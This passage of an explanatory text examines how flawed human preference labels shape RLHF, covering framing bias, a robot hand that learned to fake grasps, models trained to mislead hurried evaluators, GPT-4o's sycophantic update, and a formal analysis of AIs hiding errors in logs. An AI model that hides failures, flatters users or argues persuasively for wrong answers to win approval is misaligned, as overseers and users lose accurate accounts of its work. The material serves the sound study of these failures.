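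A model can also pass the usual test and still be biased. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, showed a gap of only 8 points, small enough to be chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, Luna leaned by 42 points towards whichever answer affirmed the question, so it tended to approve when asked if it approved and to oppose when asked if it opposed. More reasoning reduced this bias to 22 points and shrank Sonnet 4.5's gap by 70 points, but it did not remove every bias in every model.

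The wording mattered most when a model had no firm view. Huang first measured each model's view of a dilemma by asking for ratings, which gave a score θ from −1 to 1, and then fitted the formula

chance of endorsing the course = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ ± m) ÷ s))

where m is the push from the wording, with its sign depending on the version, and s is how gradually the answer changes with the view. Take m and s both as 0.2. A model with no view (θ = 0) endorses the course 73% of the time in one version and 27% in the other. A model with a strong view (θ = 0.8) endorses it 99% and 95% of the time. An evaluator who tests only easy dilemmas will therefore find little bias in a model that is quite susceptible to wording.

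Free-text answers avoided much of the problem. When the models explained their decisions in their own words, 97.5% of the responses chose a course of action clearly enough for two other models to identify it, and those decisions matched the ratings fairly well. Free-text answers are therefore a better way to find out what a model would advise, but they don't show that the advice is right. The dilemmas were also well known and may have appeared in the models' training data.

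### Choosing words for the person who asks

If a developer had a model always use the survival wording, patients with the same prospects would get the same description, but the wording might still push them towards surgery. Giving both the survival and mortality wordings seems fairer. The table does this for the cancer figures, and it lists the deaths in each period separately so that readers don't have to subtract.

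| Of 100 people | Surgery: die in this period | Surgery: alive at the end | Radiation: die in this period | Radiation: alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 10 | 90 | 0 | 100 |
| Rest of the first year | 22 | 68 | 23 | 77 |
| Second to fifth year | 34 | 34 | 55 | 22 |

Even this table is not neutral. If it stopped after one year, radiation would look better, with nine more people alive, but after five years surgery is ahead by 12. McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery was more attractive when they named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chance of surviving to a given date. A model therefore makes several choices that can affect the decision before it picks "live" or "die".

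Absolute numbers help most when a description hides how much is at stake. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study of a hypothetical vaccine that cut the risk of a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine more when told it was fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains than when told it was effective in half of cases. "Of 100 people, 10 get the disease instead of 20" is true under both descriptions and makes the size of the benefit clear, just as natural frequencies make clear what a test result means. In the disease problem, though, both descriptions already used absolute numbers.

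In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, a model could give both halves of each outcome. Under the sure programme, 200 people live and 400 die. Under the gamble, there is a one-in-three chance that everyone lives and a two-in-three chance that everyone dies. This description is no longer one-sided, but it doesn't settle which programme to recommend. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people generally want their preferences not to depend on the frame, but are often unsure how to resolve a conflict once they notice it.

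Asking what a person cares about can give the model a basis for a recommendation that neither the survival nor the mortality wording could provide. A cancer patient who badly wants to be at a daughter's wedding in three months has a reason to avoid the immediate risk of surgery. A patient with small children may care more about being alive in five years. Tversky and Kahneman similarly suggest asking how one will feel about an outcome later instead of what one wants now. They also warn that a frame can change how people experience the outcome, in which case choosing the frame is "an ethically significant act".

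The model's own question is also framed. "How much risk of dying in surgery would you accept?" draws attention to the ten deaths, and "How much would it mean to be alive in five years?" to the benefit. A model can ask both, but if Infante and colleagues are right, some patients will be forming a preference as they answer, so the model should let them change their minds.

If the patient asks what the model would do, the model could first ask itself the question in opposite ways, such as whether to book the operation and whether to cancel one already booked. Conflicting answers would suggest that it has no firm view, and it should tell the patient so. Matching answers are weaker evidence of a firm view, because Luna passed a test much like this one.

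How much an AI's wording affects real decisions is uncertain. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that people's views on sacrificing one person to save five shifted towards whichever ChatGPT advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Open advice like this is probably more persuasive than describing an outcome with "survive" rather than "die". Maier told Dolan that the 2025 study had not examined how users react to biased advice.

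Clinical evidence is no clearer. Siminoff and Fetting's *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions in the real world* studied 100 breast cancer patients and their physicians and found no significant link between the framing of outcomes and the treatment chosen. But the physicians tended to frame outcomes similarly, which would make an effect hard to detect. A trial that randomly assigned users to one of two true wordings of the same AI answer would be a better test.

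Tversky and Kahneman describe a debate over whether to pass some of the costs of card purchases on to customers. Credit-card industry representatives asked for the price difference to be called a cash discount instead of a card surcharge. Customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge. A shop's AI assistant could also favour the shop through its wording without saying anything false, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong. To detect this, an evaluator would have to keep the facts the same, change which product the shop wants to sell, and see whether the assistant's descriptions change.

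## How mistaken judgements enter preference labels

Labellers can judge only what they see, so if they misperceive what a system is doing, training can reinforce the behaviour that misled them. In 2017, for example, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping an object.

### The robot hand

OpenAI trained the hand in a simulation, where it started by moving at random. Every so often, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that came closer to the goal, and these choices trained the reward model. The method needed little human time. In another task, a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make.

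The evaluators watched the hand through a camera, and a flat picture contains little information about depth. A hand hovering between the camera and an object can look much like one grasping it. Evaluators who saw this mistook it for a grasp and preferred that clip. The reward model then gave hovering a high score, and the policy learned to hover, which was presumably easier than picking something up.

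How the system selected clips for people to compare probably didn't help expose the mistake. It mainly selected pairs for which the reward model's predictions of the better clip were least certain. If everyone mistakes hovering for grasping, their choices agree, the predictions become certain, and the system selects other pairs instead.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Evaluators then saw the scene more accurately and could label the clips correctly. Changing the wrong labels by hand would have helped less, because the same people would have misjudged the next batch of clips.

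In a simulation, a program could also have checked whether the fingers were touching the object, but OpenAI wanted a method for goals that are hard to specify in code. The repair also depended on someone noticing that the hand was holding nothing. If the developers had been misled too, the hand would have kept hovering.

### What labellers can check in the time they have

Developers often use preference labels for matters of taste. "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer," according to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which gives the example of choosing between two poems. But many answers involve both taste and fact, like the reply about the South African president that was both correct and more courteous.

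A labeller can tell that a response is courteous by reading it, but has to run a search to check a name in it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair of responses to look for seven kinds of error, and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes on each pair.

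Hosking and colleagues wanted to find out what workers rely on when they can't check everything, so they told the models to write in different tones and hid these instructions from the workers. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of the responses for errors. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone the model was told to use | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to Hosking and colleagues |
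|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The confident responses contained the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The cautious responses were probably more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers' own check was also imperfect, because they knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 responses in each tone. Still, for confident responses, the gap between the errors they found and the errors crowdworkers reported is too large to be explained by a few disputed cases.

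Factual errors also had little effect on overall quality scores. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, one group of workers marked errors and another rated quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors marked by the first group lowered it much less, perhaps because many in the second group hadn't noticed them.

The workers also had trouble judging accuracy on its own. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that the model had written for a different request, which made it irrelevant but no less factual than usual. Workers still marked it as less factual, which suggests that a bad first impression affected their other judgements. Good impressions may work the same way. Workers gave higher ratings to longer responses, up to the point where the text became repetitive, and to more assertive ones. The correlation between assertiveness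 and quality was 0.68, but this doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, because good answers may sound more confident.

The models in that study are now old, and current ones make different mistakes, but newer research still finds that labels depend on more than an answer's content. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) compared people's preferences when they read responses and when they heard the same content. Agreement between the two was close to chance. Listeners were less biased by length and paid more attention to what the user needed. Part of the preference for long answers therefore seems to come from seeing them on a page. The comparison doesn't show which set of labels was closer to the truth, but a developer could train a noticeably different model just by having raters listen to responses instead of reading them.

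Replacing the labellers with an AI may not remove these errors. Broukhim and colleagues found that synthetic ratings agreed well with human ones, and concluded that they could fully replace human labelling. That is a good argument when the goal is to match human taste. On factual questions, though, a model that is swayed by confident answers, as people are, would also agree well with human ratings and repeat their errors. *AAPOR short course 2026* (2026), a set of slides from a course on survey methods, warns that language models show some of the same biases as human labellers, including a tendency to agree and a preference for the first option.

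### Training a model to convince a hurried judge

If labellers miss errors in confident answers, a policy trained on their labels might learn to make errors they won't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

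People then judged work the models had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so the readers had to search for the relevant part or trust the model's argument. For the programs, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes each and could run their own tests.

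The training reward was meant to resemble such judgements. One reward model for the reading task learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train on. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those tests correlated more strongly with human verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

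| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

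Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly improved. In the first case, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. But those programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so the students had to rely on their tests. In one example, a wrong program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote, although it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but was easier to recognise as wrong. In the reading task, the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and one included invented economic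 statistics that an evaluator found convincing.

Other researchers later examined the code and found serious problems, especially in the reading task. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how good it sounded. In training, the policy was given only the first 482 tokens of each passage. The critics used GPT-4o to check these fragments, and it classified about 88% as not containing enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the original training, the policy ended up choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

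The critics then repeated the version with general preferences, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also used a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas in the original it had stayed near chance. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy fell back almost to chance. Even then, raising the score no longer reduced accuracy, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference.

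Wen and colleagues replied that they had used the flawed reward on purpose, but had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or prompted it to. They left the passage out of the reward model's input to imitate a person who has no time to check a long text. They also pointed out that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies can't afford to train on the full text. The critics objected that the paper hadn't mentioned these choices. They added that in the earlier experiments that inspired the design, judges without the passage had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

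The reply justifies withholding the passage from the reward model better than it justifies withholding it from the policy. A labeller with three minutes can't read the whole passage, so a reward model without it is a crude but recognisable imitation of that labeller. But the labeller's lack of time doesn't explain why the policy couldn't see the passage either. A policy that can't find the right answer can raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers want the model to have the information it needs. They do show that arguments trained to score well with a reward model that lacks the passage can also mislead people who have the passage but little time to read it.

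The programming result holds up better. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect. A larger reason for caution is that only ten people judged the programs, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant. A developer could also easily use more than two simple tests.

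Two further experiments suggest that the quality of the evidence behind the reward matters a great deal. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often. In the critics' corrected run, the model also became more accurate once the reward model was given the passage. This is much like giving the robot's evaluators the white lines, and theorists have studied mathematically what happens when a labeller sees only part of the situation. However, the critics did not run a new study with people, so their result does not show whether the model's remaining mistakes were easier to spot.

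### Ratings from users

Paid labellers work from instructions, usually on someone else's question, while users who give a thumbs-up have no instructions, decide which answers to rate, and often have a personal stake in what the answer says. Users sometimes know things no labeller could, such as whether advice fits their situation. But someone who asks whether to quit their job to start a business may give a thumbs-up because the model praised the plan.

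OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly for this reason. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the new version as sycophantic, saying that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

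The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the update's combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

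This explanation is plausible but incomplete. OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and OpenAI thought memory could make sycophancy worse in some cases. The account therefore doesn't show that the ratings alone would have caused the problem.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The results looked good, but the tests relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the training, which helps explain why OpenAI missed the model's sycophancy. If people reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and testing. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and none of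 the pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up can accurately record that the user liked an answer. The error then comes from treating it as evidence that the answer was true or the advice was good. With the robot hand, the evaluators themselves were mistaken, because they wanted a grasp and wrongly believed they had seen one. White lines would not have helped with GPT-4o, because the users could already see the praise. A developer would need another kind of evidence, such as whether people still thought the advice was good a month later. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when tests with users looked good.

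Voters on sites like Chatbot Arena choose their own questions, as other users do, but compare two answers side by side, as labellers do. Wen and colleagues note that these voters are often anonymous, untrained and quick, spending perhaps a minute on a comparison. They also note that companies use the votes to train, evaluate and advertise their models. If many voters make the same error, a model's ranking could therefore improve without the model getting any better.

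### Labelling as survey design

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers depend on how a question is asked. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, argue that AI developers should learn from this work, because few of them are trained to collect data from people. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, describe RLHF as a form of survey, since developers collect people's judgements, filter them and combine them into one signal. They also compare it to content moderation, because the result determines what a model may say.

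Opinion pollsters try not to suggest answers, but in RLHF, developers tell labellers in advance what good behaviour is. If these instructions contain a mistake, labellers who follow them carefully will all make it. Developers then often remove or average away disagreement between labellers. D'Alonzo and colleagues examined OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards and concluded that companies disclose too little about their labelling for outsiders to assess it properly. They also found that current practice falls short of survey standards in defining whose views the labellers are supposed to represent.

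The wording of the question can matter even when the goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move cost one point, each coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. Suppose one path goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while another goes three moves towards it and collects none. The first has the better score so far (−1 against −3), but it leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal, so it will finish four points behind. Someone judging by points so far will prefer the first path, while someone judging by the quality of the decisions will prefer the second.

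Someone who judges by points so far and someone who judges decisions can both understand the game perfectly and want the highest final score. The researchers could move people towards either way of judging by training them, displaying the relevant numbers or, in some settings, just changing the question. Training worked well in the original game, but it failed for one of the two ways of judging when people had to apply what they had learned to a new game, possibly because they were tired. A developer who assumes that labellers judge by points so far, when they are judging decisions, will misread labels that contain no mistake.

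Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train an AI. This could improve some labels. A labeller who knows the Ebbinghaus drawing might mark the circles as equal, though they look different, because they think a model should learn the true sizes. But a developer then can't tell whether a label records what the labeller thinks or what the labeller wants the model to say.

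Some remedies are simple. The slides from *AAPOR short course 2026* recommend defining terms on the screen, avoiding questions that ask two things at once and testing the form before using it. "Which answer is more helpful and accurate?" is a bad question because a labeller may find one answer more helpful and the other more accurate. Asking about accuracy first may also change the result. In Hosking and colleagues' study, errors were more closely related to overall ratings among workers who had just checked for errors than among workers who gave only a rating. The researchers treat this as a bias, but a developer who wants facts to count for more could use it.

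Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether some labels reflect any preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people apparently had no settled opinion, but answered anyway. Labellers may do the same when they have to rate something they have never thought about. Others may form a preference on the spot, which then depends on the wording or on which answer came first.

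Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent labellers in two existing datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing almost any labellers would reverse some close votes, but the researchers found that the inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, which random error would not do. These results don't show that the new verdicts are right, because harm is partly a matter of values and measurement can't confirm either majority's verdict.

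Consistency is also a poor test for misperception. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people give the same answer at different times, with different wording and in a different order. Someone who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp could pass all these checks, because the hand looks the same each time. The researchers acknowledge a similar limit for words. If one labeller always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will be consistent but they will disagree.

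Developers can give less weight to labels they have reason to doubt, but they first need to find out which errors their labellers share. For factual matters, they could include cases with known answers when they try out the form. For example, before training the robot hand, OpenAI could have shown evaluators a few clips in which the hand was known to be empty and counted how many evaluators reported a grasp.

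## What a reward model learns from mistaken labels

If 70% of evaluators mistake an empty robot hand for a grasping one, training turns that proportion into a score. The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The left side is the chance that a labeller picks output A over output B, and r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two outputs. The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. The rationality parameter, β, is a positive number that measures how reliably choices follow the difference in value. Labellers choose almost at random when β is close to 0 and nearly always pick the more valuable output when it is very large.

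Developers know the choices and want the values, so they use the formula in reverse:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(share who chose A ÷ share who chose B) ÷ β

Doubling every value and halving β would leave the predicted choices unchanged, so developers usually set β to 1 and let the scores take whatever scale fits.

Suppose 70% of labellers prefer a wrong answer to a right one. With β at 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. With β at 2, the gap is 0.42, but the wrong answer scores higher for every positive β.

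Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the gap more precise but does not reduce this error. With 100 independent labels, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.42 to 1.27. With 10,000, it runs from 0.80 to 0.89.

The labels cover many pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from what the pairs have in common. If labellers prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones across thousands of pairs, the model will probably also give a high score to a confident wrong answer that nobody has labelled.

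### Random error and shared error

Careless labelling does less damage. Suppose 90% of attentive labellers would prefer the right answer, but a fifth of the labels come from people who click without reading. The right answer then wins 82% of the time, and its lead in reward falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Random clicks pull the result towards 50%, so they can weaken a correct preference but can't reverse it.

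A lower β describes careless labellers fairly well, but it can't describe people who value the truth and still pick the wrong answer 70% of the time, because the formula gives the more valuable output at least a 50% chance of being chosen. If the formula is fitted to these people's choices, it implies that they value the wrong answer more.

Whether an error is random can depend on working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers labels that depend on a labeller's passing state, such as distress after reading upsetting material. The effects of these states average out if the states are independent and push judgements in no particular direction, but not if working conditions push many labellers the same way for a long time.

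Suppose a fifth of the labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a soothing reply. The share of all labels favoring that reply then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the reward model's score for it rises by about 0.12.

Labellers who work under the same conditions also provide less independent evidence than their numbers suggest. A standard correction from survey statistics is

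effective number of labels = number of labels ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of labellers in each group that shares conditions, ρ is the correlation between their judgements, and each labeller gives one label. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but a developer who treats the labels as independent will be far too sure of the result.

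These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF labellers, and most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material all day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect on preference labels as a hypothesis to test.

### How training enlarges a small gap

The policy can end up more one-sided than the labellers were. If training finds the best trade-off between the reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, then for any two answers

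odds after training = odds before training × e^(score gap ÷ τ)

where τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the right one otherwise, and the wrong answer's score is 0.85 higher. With τ at 1, the trained policy gives the wrong answer 21% of the time. With τ at 0.5 it does so 38% of the time, and with τ at 0.1, 99.8%. In the last case, the policy almost always gives an answer that 30% of labellers rejected. Even the small gap of 0.12 for the soothing reply would more than triple its odds at that setting.

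Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this relationship to explain why models often agree more with users' false beliefs after RLHF. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies receive more reward than corrections. The highest scores count for more as the penalty weakens. The change also depends on how often the model agreed before RLHF. If it never agreed with a particular false belief, there is no agreement for training to amplify, but an undecided model can shift a lot.

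They tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a language model's first reply. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the final answer more likely to agree with the user on questions where agreement had scored better, and more likely to correct the user on the others. So the same procedure can make a model more or less truthful, depending on whether agreement or correction scores higher.

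The experiment doesn't show that labellers caused the lean, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer can't reliably reward a correction, even if it was trained on perfect labels. The replies were also written for the experiment, and real models may agree with users more subtly. The theory assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation.

Shapira and colleagues also found that agreement can win most comparisons without getting the higher average score, because the average depends on how much each reply wins or loses by. Suppose nine agreeing replies each beat the correction 60% of the time, and a tenth is so obnoxious that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons. But the nine replies each score 0.41 above the correction and the tenth scores 4.60 below it, so the average agreeing reply scores about 0.09 below the correction.

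Labellers might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they might share the user's misconception and think the agreeing reply is the accurate one. If the second reason is common, the bias towards agreement should be worse when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do with a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

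### When labellers judge by what seems to have happened

Labellers with good values and sound reasoning may still reward the wrong thing, because they have to guess what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this using an AI that installs software while the labeller sees only a log. The AI can hide error messages, so a log that doesn't mention a program could have several explanations.

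In their model, the labeller assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened and judges the log by its average value:

apparent value = sum of (probability the labeller gives to each possibility × its value)

The labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of actual ones. A developer who applies the ordinary formula to those choices will recover the apparent values, and training will then maximise how good the outcomes look.

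Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failure 0, and the labeller thinks a blank log means success 80% of the time. The AI can also write a fuller log that proves it succeeded, but this lowers the value by 0.1 because the user has to read it.

| What happened | Actual value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, blank log | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
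| Success, fuller log | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, error hidden | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Failure, error shown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The overestimation error is how much better an outcome looks than it is, and the underestimation error is how much worse it looks. A hidden failure and a silent success get the same score. The fuller log scores higher than either, although the user would have been better off with the silent success.

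Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one with the highest actual value. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its apparent value and its average overestimation error are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower, which gives the labeller a truer picture, but its actual value is lower too. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

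Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, that the labeller chooses in the way just described, and that comparisons are unlimited. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best in apparent value but not in actual value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best in actual value but not in apparent value.

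The proof is short. For any policy,

apparent value − actual value = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

Switching from the best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the actual value, so the left side increases. The right side must increase too, so the overestimation error has risen or the underestimation error has fallen.

Suppose the installation succeeds 60% of the time. An AI that leaves the log blank after a success and shows its errors has an actual value of 0.6 and an apparent value of 0.48. An AI that proves its successes and hides its failures has an actual value of 0.54, but its apparent value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86. Compared with the first AI, the second shows deceptive inflation, since its average overestimation error is 0.32 instead of 0, and overjustification, since its average underestimation error is 0 instead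 of 0.12.

This depends on the labeller not realising that a blank log always means failure once the AI proves every success. A labeller who realised this would value a blank log at 0. Lang and colleagues point out that apparent and actual value would match for a labeller who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaved, though they consider such a labeller unrealistic.

Ordinary suspicion may not be enough to stop an AI from hiding its errors. In one of the paper's examples, the AI can try to install a second program or stop after the first. With suitable numbers, a visible failure scores −5, while a hidden failure scores −6 because the user also dislikes the hiding. A log that doesn't mention the second program could mean a hidden failure or no attempt, which scores 0. A labeller who is 80% sure of a hidden failure rates this log −4.8, slightly better than the −5 for a visible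 failure. Hiding errors therefore earns the AI a better rating until the labeller is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure.

A more suspicious labeller can instead train the AI to make an attempt it should skip. Suppose the second installation has only a 10% chance of success, and success is worth 10 points. An attempt loses 3.5 points on average, so the AI should stop. But a labeller who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values an honest decision to stop at −5.4. Training then favours the attempt, because the labeller can see its result and scores it at −3.5 on average.

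Lang and colleagues trained simple policies on simulated labels for this example, and the behaviour changed at the predicted levels of suspicion. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but can't show how often real labellers hold such beliefs. Real labellers also reason less carefully than the theory assumes, and the researchers expect that this won't help.

The same analysis covers people who see everything and still misjudge it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an outcome by its features and allow the features a person believes it has to differ from its real ones, even when nothing is hidden. A labeller may read every line of a mathematical proof and wrongly believe it is correct, or misjudge the sizes of the Ebbinghaus circles. *RLHS* (2025) extends the point to predictions, since a user who rates business advice today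 must guess how the business will do.

### What knowing the labeller's beliefs would reveal

A developer who knew the labeller's beliefs could interpret the labels better. Suppose the developer knows that the labeller takes a blank log to mean an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. If a visible failure counts as 0, the labels show that the blank log is worth 0.8 to the labeller, so

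0.8 × value of success + 0.2 × value of hidden failure = 0.8

One solution correctly gives success a value of 1 and hidden failure a value of 0. Another gives success 0.5 and hidden failure 2, so an AI trained on those values would prefer to fail and hide the failure. Both solutions predict the same choices between logs, so more labels of this kind could never rule out the wrong one.

Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the labels leave undetermined about the values. In general, if the developer knows the labeller's beliefs exactly, the labels determine the values except for an added constant, which doesn't matter for training, and any change that cancels out in the labeller's averages. For example, raising the value of a hidden failure by 2 and lowering that of success by 0.5 leaves the average unchanged, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 × 0.5.

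A different observation can remove the ambiguity. If the labeller thinks a blank log after a very short run is equally likely to mean success or hidden failure, labels for that log provide a second equation:

0.5 × value of success + 0.5 × value of hidden failure = 0.5

Only the correct values satisfy both equations. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the labeller's beliefs about the available observations are varied enough that adding and subtracting them in suitable amounts can reproduce the real features of every possible outcome.

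Knowing the labeller's beliefs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Lang and colleagues simulated four cases in which ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy, and taking the labeller's beliefs into account led to the right one in three. The fourth failed because different values fit the same labels. One of the successes had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also construct an example in which some of the values that fit the labels lead to worse policies than maximising appearances does.

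If there is no ambiguity, slightly wrong assumptions about a person's beliefs cause only slightly wrong values. That is reassuring, given that Lang and Forré consider exact models of those beliefs unrealistic, since developers don't even have a list of the features that people think in.

### Why choices alone cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it is impossible to infer both people's values and their errors from their choices without further assumptions, however many choices are studied. They treat behaviour as the result of a hidden reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a hidden planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that would produce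 that behaviour from that reward function.

The proof takes one line, because a planner can always produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. It applies even to an observer who can predict everything a person would do in any situation. For example, a labeller who rejects the answer "the circles are the same size" may want the truth and misperceive the drawing, or may want answers that match how things look and have made no mistake.

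Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by picking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and three absurd theories come out among the simplest:

- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
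- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails to get it.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A believable theory is longer because it has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, but the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Any believable theory also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the wants and the planner are both reversed.

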